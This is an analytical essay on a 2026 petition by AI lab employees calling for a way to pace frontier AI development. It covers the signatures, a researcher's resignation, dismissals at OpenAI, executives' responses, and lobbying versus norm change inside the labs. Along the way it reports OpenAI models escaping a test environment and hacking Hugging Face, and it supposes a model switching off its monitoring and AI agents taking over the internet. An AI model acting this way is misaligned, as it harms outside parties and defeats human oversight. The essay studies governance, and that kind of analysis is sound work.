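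## A test case: AI company staff call for a slowdown in 2026

Between late July and mid-September 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement that the world might need a way to slow AI development. Some went further and said the companies should slow down now, and within days several chief executives were saying something similar. The episode is a good test of whether the range of acceptable opinion inside these companies can change, because its main events have dates, readers could count the signatures, and outsiders can see some of what the companies did next.

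### Before anyone signed

On 4 June, before the petition, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. It disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

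On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss what to do, according to nine people cited in The Irish Times. Many of the employees agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly.

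### What the petition asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement of three short paragraphs, appeared online on 28 July. Its signatories warn that if companies automate AI research, the capabilities of AI systems may grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

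The staff did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some news reports missed this. Gold's CNN story began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. An engineer who read only the coverage could have concluded that a thousand of her peers wanted an immediate slowdown. She would then have overestimated their support, whereas the mistake that usually keeps people quiet is underestimating it.

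The list grew from 1,134 signatures on the evening of 28 July, when akrolsmir copied it, to 1,224 the next day, when thezvi wrote about it, and 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison mentioned it on his blog. OpenAI employees accounted for 330 of the first 1,134. If their share stayed the same, about 385 had signed by 2 August, so reports of nearly 400 signatures from OpenAI staff probably refer to this petition rather than a second one.

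Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic cofounders signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, and Demis Hassabis was not on the list either. Their absence doesn't mean they objected. Altman said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down to give society time to catch up. thezvi found only Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, conspicuously missing.

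The organisers seem to have thought about how the list would look. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name but that they "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

thezvi also quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask of how much of each workforce had signed by that evening, using employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
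|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The employee numbers include people in sales and recruitment, who may never have seen the petition. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's true share is probably even lower. But even at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, nine in ten employees did not. Some may have disagreed with the petition, and others may have been busy, cautious or unaware of it. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee, which probably mattered more to colleagues than the percentages did.

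### What the signatories agreed on

By that evening 70 signatories had added public comments, which show that they could sign without agreeing on much. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace of progress was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that trying to build things smarter than humans, when nobody knows how to control them, is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". The Decoder also noted that the signatories disagreed.

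Nate Soares called the petition decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it still played down the danger. He objected most to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that a reader would take it to mean that models sometimes break into other companies' computers, while many signatories meant that a later AI might replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose and thought this was the right choice. The signatories therefore got wide agreement that safety might deserve more time, but they left open what they meant by safety, so a manager could reasonably read the petition as a request for better computer security.

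Neel Nanda had doubted that even 50 lab employees would demand the shutdown of every lab. The signatories asked for much less, and Nanda was one of them. He wrote that it was "obviously good" to have the option of a coordinated change of pace. Micah Carroll of OpenAI came closer than most to demanding a shutdown. He wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", but he too asked only for the means to carry one out.

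OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Google replied with a general commitment to developing AI safely. Meta declined to comment to CNN. OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed after their company's endorsement took almost no risk, but the first to sign could not have been as sure how their company would react.

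### Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, the language became blunter. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). His job had been to make models more capable, so he could not be dismissed as a safety researcher seeking more funding. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the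 pressure it was under, though he did not accuse either company of faking it.

In the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Timur Kuran would call this preference falsification. If Coxon was right, employees had been taking their cue from leaders who were also understating their fears in public. But his account is the only evidence outsiders have of what executives told him.

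He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he said he therefore had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. At least in his case, that answers the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread so widely when others had said much the same. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and also complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Coxon's job, the money he gave up and the summer's hacks may all have helped his post spread, but one viral post is not enough to tell which mattered, and luck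 also affects what spreads online.

The Anthropic employee who wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying" added, "It's just public-facing now." The colleague who wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public thought this was good. These messages suggest that Coxon changed what people were willing to say outside the company more than what they believed. But people who join a group chat about AI risk are not a random sample of staff, and someone who thought Coxon was wrong might have stayed out of it that week.

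Other employees soon spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon the same day. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down", and that Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". All three, like Coxon, had already signed the July petition, which had a long list of signatories and avoided the word "extinction". In September they spoke individually and in their own words. Threshold models predict this sort of sequence, in which people take a small risk alongside others, then a larger one after seeing someone else take it without serious consequences.

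Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, said people had long been scared of seeming too alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". ControlAI benefits from that impression, so the reporters' interviews with a dozen employees are better evidence. Six said staff were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Two said colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed.

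Some employees wanted something more durable than a letter. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had started as an informal project. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people considering resigning also ask themselves "how to use your leverage in staying". A permanent group could notice that a company had quietly dropped a promise and respond within days, whereas petition organisers have to start again each time. It could also make it easier for managers to identify employees they consider troublemakers.

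### What the chief executives said

That week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals. He also said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the Saturday, four days after Coxon's post. His plan called for access for outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then worldwide coordination, perhaps with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Singh notes that Amodei wanted companies to take more time to make each model safe, not to stop training models.

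When others proposed a slowdown in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he now considered the situation "totally different" because current systems provide far more evidence of what they can do and how they fail. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could substantially reduce the risk if companies used the time well. He feared that without more caution, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

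Altman replied that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, 2026). If so, OpenAI's leaders were already discussing it before Coxon resigned.

After these statements, an engineer at either company could quote her chief executive in support of slower development, but not in support of her company slowing down before the others did. Staff had urged their executives to pause, and the executives had mostly replied that the industry should slow down together. A coordinated slowdown had therefore become acceptable to propose, but it is less clear that a halt by one company had.

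### Brockman's donations

OpenAI's staff won something more definite in a dispute over political donations. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strong AI safety regulation. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

One employee told Transformer that staff had complained to OpenAI's global affairs team about its links to the group. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify the relationship. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which is based on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview of the post.

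The June post was about the company, and Brockman could still give his own money. By early October he had abandoned plans to donate millions more. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message, obtained by The New York Times, in which he wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

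So employees got their way by asking awkward questions at meetings and in the office chat over several months, without a strike or a mass resignation. Brockman's own explanation supports this account, since he mentioned the effect on people at the company. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives who had worked to make the super PAC's money politically toxic. Both may be right, because politicians' attacks on the donations gave staff more reason to be embarrassed by them, and that embarrassment gave Brockman more reason to listen.

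The concession has limits. The super PAC kept the $25 million, and "at this time" leaves Brockman free to change his mind. OpenAI said it neither funded nor directed the group, but Transformer found that one of the group's operatives had called the company a "corporate funder" with "a say". Brockman also gave up something that his company's main business did not depend on, as Google did when it gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018. His staff changed a senior executive's behaviour, but that is weak evidence that they could delay a model.

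### Three dismissals

After the petition, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI alleged that they had shared information with an outside AI safety organisation. It said they had violated its policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information" and broken "the trust essential to our work".

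The researchers replied in an open letter that they had acted in line with OpenAI's mission and "within the working norms of the time". They wrote that before their dismissal, staff could disagree openly, and the company encouraged them to draw on the expertise of independent safety groups. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs allowed, and said they had discussed these dealings with board members and top executives. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI models whose workings would be harder to monitor. They also said that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive about it.

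They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and not to use their dismissal as an excuse to break it. They wanted it to keep its most advanced models easy to monitor and to let its safety researchers continue talking to outside colleagues. Wang later wrote that OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter.

The two accounts could both be true. A company can have a strict written rule about confidential information but in practice let safety researchers consult outsiders. If it then enforces the written rule, an employee it dismisses may have broken that rule while working the way everyone else did. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what information was shared and who approved it.

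All three had signed the petition, but OpenAI's chief scientist and hundreds of their colleagues had too, so signing it is unlikely to be the reason.

The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever side was right. The three dismissed employees wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next, "without being told why". To be safe, an employee who doesn't know exactly what her colleagues did wrong has to avoid anything similar, including conversations the company would have allowed.

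The evidence that this happened is weak, though, because it comes from three people who no longer worked at OpenAI and were in dispute with it. OpenAI's staff may have been frightened, or may have believed the company's version and carried on as before. An anonymous survey could show which, if employees trusted OpenAI to keep it anonymous. The Brockman dispute shows at least that staff pressure could succeed at OpenAI in the same year that others lost their jobs.

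### Why it happened in 2026

The hack may not be the main explanation for the petition, although it is the obvious one. It came a week earlier, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Coxon said such incidents had increased his fears. But Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before the petition. If the hack had been the main cause, one might also expect the most signatures from OpenAI, whose models carried it out, yet its staff signed at about a third of the rate of Anthropic's. OpenAI's staff may have been more afraid to sign, or Anthropic may have hired more people who were already worried.

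In their comments, signatories wrote much more about the speed of progress than about the hack, which hardly any of them mentioned. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do and still found the recent pace shocking. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had been writing code by hand a year earlier but now gave Claude high-level instructions and let it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said the models did more of the work every month. Amodei gave the same reason for changing his mind. The signatories may have left out the hack because it embarrassed colleagues at OpenAI, or because the petition was about automated research. Still, growing capabilities explain why Anthropic acted in June, which the hack alone can't.

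They are not really separate causes, since weaker models could not have escaped and hacked a company. But capabilities grew all year, so they don't explain why so many people spoke out in the second week of September. Coxon's resignation explains the timing, since several employees spoke within four days of it and the reporters heard from staff at four companies who were discussing it. His influence on the chief executives is harder to establish. Pachocki had written against racing two days earlier, and Altman had talked of slowing down in July. Amodei's essay was 3,800 words long, so he may have begun it before Coxon resigned and then hurried to publish it.

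The executives also had an interest in a coordinated slowdown. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it loses far fewer if they slow down too. Government help would also reduce the risk of breaking competition law. The petition therefore asked for the kind of slowdown that would harm the companies least, and OpenAI had helped to word it. A cynic might conclude that the companies were using their employees to lobby for them.

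That theory explains the wording better than the timing. Companies were already under competitive pressure in 2023, when Amodei saw little sense in slowing down. The theory also doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares and accused his employer of recklessness. But the hack may have persuaded executives that regulation was coming anyway. If so, it would have made sense to ask early for a version they could accept, even if they were sincerely afraid.

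More capable models probably did the most to change people's minds, and the hack gave them a reason to say so in July. The petition and Coxon's resignation then showed employees how many others agreed, while the executives' interests limited what the petition asked for. The evidence for this order is mostly what people said about their own motives, and no comparable group of lab employees saw the same models without the petition. The closest comparison is SpaceXAI, whose staff could read the same news. The company was still conspicuously missing from the list, which suggests that news alone was not enough. Musk did write "Dario is right" in September, but by then agreeing did not commit him to anything.

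### What the companies did

Some of the summer's caution came from government requirements rather than staff pressure. Before the petition, as Nolan describes, US officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. These cases are therefore not evidence of a new norm.

OpenAI's first response to the hack also came too early for the petition to have caused it. OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model involved and cut off its researchers' access to it, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some evaluations while adding more monitoring and safeguards. But several outside experts thought the hack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged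 to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the hack had crossed that threshold. A properly working norm would have required the company to answer.

Later decisions are more promising. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September over faults similar to those that had worried staff all summer. Altman told Fortune that safety also made this "an ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). The most direct evidence that employees affected what the labs did, as well as what they said, is Fortune's earlier report that the companies had paused some training partly because of staff concern.

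Anthropic's record after Amodei's essay is mixed. It released new versions of its leading models on 9 November. Three weeks later, it paused further releases and postponed its next pretraining run until January. The delay is a real change in conduct, but executives chose it and set its length. Anthropic's staff still have no rule they could use to demand another delay if the safety work is unfinished in January.

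## How changing norms from within differs from lobbying

A law could give Anthropic's staff the rule they lack, but someone would first have to lobby for it. Lobbying means trying to influence the decisions of legislators or officials. Many safety advocates both lobby and try to change norms inside the labs, sometimes with the same document.

| | Changing norms inside a lab | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
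| Audience | Colleagues, managers, executives | Legislators, officials and their staff |
| What changes | An expectation | A rule |
| Why the audience listens | The speaker's skill and standing at work | Votes, money, expertise, or the number of people behind the speaker |
| Cost of ignoring the result | Disapproval, perhaps a lost promotion | Fines, lawsuits, a blocked product |
| Visibility | Low, unless something leaks | Partly public, through hearings and filings |
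| How it comes undone | Quietly, often when leaders or competition change | Usually through another public decision |
| Duties on the speaker | Confidentiality | Registration and disclosure, for many paid lobbyists |
| Typical failure | The company absorbs the advocate | The industry captures the regulator |

The biggest practical difference is enforcement. Dario Amodei compared the outside evaluators he was inviting into Anthropic to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A contract that size gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, though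 the firm may still report problems honestly.

Laws are also harder to drop quietly than company policies. Anthropic ended its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, but California's legislators would have to vote in public to repeal SB 53. Executive orders are an exception, since a new president can revoke them with a signature.

The people who know most about a lab's models are often the least free to tell legislators about them. A lobbyist can speak to legislators for the company as long as she files the required reports. An engineer can send her colleagues a memo without registering, but her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to show the same memo to a senator unless a whistleblower law protects her.

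Both efforts can fail because people come to depend on the companies they are supposed to influence. An advocate relies on her company for her salary and her access to executives, so she may gradually stop asking for anything they would refuse. A regulator relies on the industry for information and expertise. Economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites his theory as one reason to distrust Amodei's proposals.

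### Cases that fit neither column

The July 2026 staff petition "Pacing the Frontier" was lobbying, since it asked the US government for help and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. But it also showed employees how many of their colleagues wanted a way to slow down, and they would have learned this even if no official had read it. Amodei's signature probably gave officials more reason to take the request seriously, but it also meant that Anthropic's staff could learn less about one another's views from the petition, because it takes little courage to agree with the boss.

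Earlier petitions were also aimed at both developers and regulators. Some signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause told interviewers they hoped it would prompt regulators to act and give cautious developers an excuse to slow down.

A 2024 letter supporting California's Senate Bill 1047 is closer to pure lobbying, but its signatories took more of a risk with their employers. The bill would have required companies to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter that September. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that it was "feasible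 and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers.

OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a count of 37 people who signed a statement supporting the bill and worked at companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some people signed anonymously. The word "feasible" was probably the most useful part of the statement, because the engineers who would run a test can judge a company's claim that it is impractical, which legislators can't easily do.

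Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days later. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), which technical testimony doesn't address. So the letter failed as lobbying. It may have made disagreement easier inside the companies, but nobody seems to have measured that. Far more OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition, but they were agreeing with their employer, so the larger number isn't evidence that they had become braver.

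Sometimes a company lobbies for rules that its staff consider too weak. Amodei proposed federal legislation in November 2026 but wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, the Anthropic manager who called the attempt to build things smarter than humans suicidal, would presumably want more. She would be trying to change what her company considers reasonable if she argued with Anthropic's policy team about the proposal, but she would be lobbying, possibly against her employer, if she wrote to her senator.

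Staff have good reason to argue about such proposals early, because once a weak bill becomes law, a manager can answer a request for more testing by saying the company already complies. Staff can sometimes influence a company's political activity, as the dispute over Greg Brockman's donations showed.

Whistleblower protection laws are won through lobbying, but their purpose is to make it safer for employees to speak up. SB 1047 contained such protections, so the signatories of the 2024 letter were partly asking the state to reduce the risk they took by dissenting.

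Outside raters who try to shame a lab take no part in its launch decisions and have no power to fine it, so a low grade matters only if staff, recruits or customers care about it. These raters are trying to change the company's norms from outside, unless they write mainly for legislators, in which case they are lobbying.

Legislators can also petition companies to adopt a norm. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026) called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". According to the California State Senate, the lawmakers wanted the labs to immediately negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties would verify. They stressed that an agreement would not replace legislation.

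At the end of that month Donald Trump presented a one-page accord on "super intelligence", which six technology executives signed, including Amodei, Brockman and Elon Musk. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so for now it is a norm with a president's backing. Its measures could later become law, and engineers at companies that signed can already quote it to their managers.

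### Companies that ask for rules

AI companies lobbied for regulation much more openly in 2026 than in 2024. In June, Anthropic proposed that the government require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed writing his September plan for evaluators and speed limits into law.

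On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The bills covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, chatbots for children, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. In May, staff had pressed him about OpenAI's links to Leading the Future. Their pressure may have contributed to the change, but he didn't mention it, and the summer's hacks gave him an obvious reason to act without it.

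Critics suspect these companies want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle". This is plausible, since an established lab can spread the cost of auditors and lawyers over far more revenue than a new one.

OpenAI's proposal partly answers the charge that safety rules protect large companies from competition, because its requirements would apply only to the handful of well-resourced labs with the most capable systems. SB 1047 also exempted anyone who trained cheaper models, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. If safety rules reliably protected large companies, these three should have been more supportive. But companies may oppose rules that legislators write and still welcome rules they have drafted themselves, so it is useful to compare the text a company proposes with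 the text it opposes.

### Why laws and norms need each other

David Krueger, one of the 17 safety specialists interviewed in 2023 and 2024, warned that passing laws might not be enough without norms that make them seem legitimate. He gave the example of the speed limit, which most people don't treat as something they absolutely must obey, and everyone expects some speeding. He expected strong incentives to use AI for more and more things, which would make limits on its use hard to maintain unless people disapproved of breaking them.

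Krueger was talking about how people use AI, but his point applies at least as well to the labs. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. The state can't see most of what happens inside a lab, so someone there has to notice an event, recognise it as an incident and pass it on. If a model switches off its monitoring during a test and the engineers regard that as an ordinary bug, they may never tell the person who files the reports. The law would then fail even though no one had decided to break it.

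Laws can also create the norms that help them work. An engineer who repeatedly files incident reports because the law requires it may come to see filing them as part of competent engineering. So advocates can ask for a law before a lab's culture changes, though the law will probably work badly at first if nobody inside the lab believes in it.

A norm at one company has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't bind the company's rivals. Axios described the general view among AI leaders that July as being that a slowdown might soon be necessary but no lab could risk slowing down alone. A lab whose staff insist on an extra month of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't test, and then the researchers and money it needs to keep testing.

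How much a law would add depends on why the labs are racing. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a race between two players by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on four things: the gap in capability between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Four situations can result:

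- In "Safe Harmony", both players pause.
- In "Trust", both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up.

The article applies the model to the United States and China, but rival labs face a similar choice. In the "Trust" situation, safety norms at both labs might be enough, provided each can check on the other. In "Preemption", each side still wants to race, so a promise would probably collapse without penalties for breaking it. In "Subversion", an advocate who persuades everyone at one lab may only help its trailing rival.

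Compliance is hard to check in any of these situations. According to the article, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Employees can see the difference, so an agreement between labs would depend partly on staff willing to report cheating by their own company.

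Amodei thinks critics underestimate how far a single company's norms can spread. In what he calls a "race to the top", other companies copy published safety methods as well as the practices that win recruits. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. This race probably spreads practices that require little sacrifice compared with the value of a good researcher, but no recruit is valuable enough to make a rival give up its next model.

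### The fear of breaking antitrust law

If no lab can slow down alone, several could agree to slow down together, but American law treats many agreements between competitors with suspicion. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

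If three labs agreed not to train a larger model for six months, a court might call that a restriction on output, and the law firm thinks a safety justification probably wouldn't make it legal. If the same labs instead funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, the arrangement would have a much better chance of holding up in court, even if it delayed the next model by the same six months.

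Specialists disagree about how antitrust law would treat an agreement between AI labs to slow down. Clubic's French report *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the labs limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed shared safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that the law already protects them.

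Antitrust law can also punish companies for agreeing to be less careful. Clubic cites carmakers that cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission imposed penalties of about a billion dollars.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that a slowdown would give paying customers less for their money. They also cite the July petition as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier. Employees signed that petition to influence the government or one another, but the lawsuit quotes it against their employers. American courts generally protect joint appeals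 to the government from antitrust claims, so the petition should carry less legal risk than an agreement between the companies.

Amodei had asked for government mediation or a waiver. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Lehane agreed that the companies could cooperate on safety without one, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that they were already discussing an industry standards body. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose structured safety talks instead.

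Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a letter from the Justice Department saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. The Chamber had opposed SB 1047, but the experts' answers varied widely, and one wanted the government to regulate AI directly because developers' incentives could not be trusted.

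None of this prevents a lab from delaying its own launch. Even the subscribers who are suing don't object to companies slowing down individually. An engineer whose manager cites antitrust law as a reason not to finish a safety test can reply that it doesn't apply. But executives have mostly endorsed slowing down together. The law is an obstacle to that, and employees can't remove it by changing their colleagues' minds.

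### Where effort does more good

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the think tank CeSIA argues for putting more effort into advocacy aimed at governments. The essay mainly compares advocacy with research, but much of its argument also applies to work inside companies. According to the essay, labs already know many good safety practices but don't adopt them because of competitive pressure, so someone has to enforce them. In SaferAI's ratings, a company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 59 per cent, far above any actual company.

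The essay also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. With a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown, he first put the risk at 7 per cent and later at 19. Even 19 per cent is less than half the risk in a world like today's, but these are one person's judgements, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. They also compare today's world with one where an agreement has succeeded, so they don't measure how likely an advocate is to help bring one about.

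Industry lobbyists far outnumber lobbyists for safety. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The head of CeSIA, who discloses an interest because CeSIA does this kind of work, infers that each additional advocate can make a large difference, and estimates that a majority of the most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. But against so many industry lobbyists, a few more advocates might make little difference.

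People who favour working inside companies can reply that a lab could change its testing next week, while a law may take years and still leave engineers to decide what counts as a serious failure. Lehane likewise wrote that "Laws alone will not make advanced AI safe", although a company that prefers to set its own rules has reason to say so. The head of CeSIA also considers advocacy aimed at lab employees promising, partly because chief executives can get meetings with heads of state and employees can influence what the executives say in them.

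Others would focus on winning public support. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence without allies. He wants to work with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which called for an end to the AI race, drew a couple of hundred people at most. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement covering all those concerns would drop extinction risk, and that advocates would lose their credibility as experts. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. That supports Leicht's fear, but it also supports McCoy's view that advocates need allies to get extinction risk into legislation at all.

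Elmore is more optimistic about the public, writing that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns. The head of CeSIA says that few people mention AI when asked an open question about the country's problems. Both could be right, because people often express concern about a subject once a pollster names it. Politicians deciding what could lose them an election have more reason to care about unprompted answers.

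Governments can also act faster than many people expect. In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic suspend two models. Elmore calls this a partial pause "in one swoop". No staff campaign has stopped a model that quickly. But officials used that power for their own reasons, and an advocate who helps strengthen it can't be sure they will use it as she wants.

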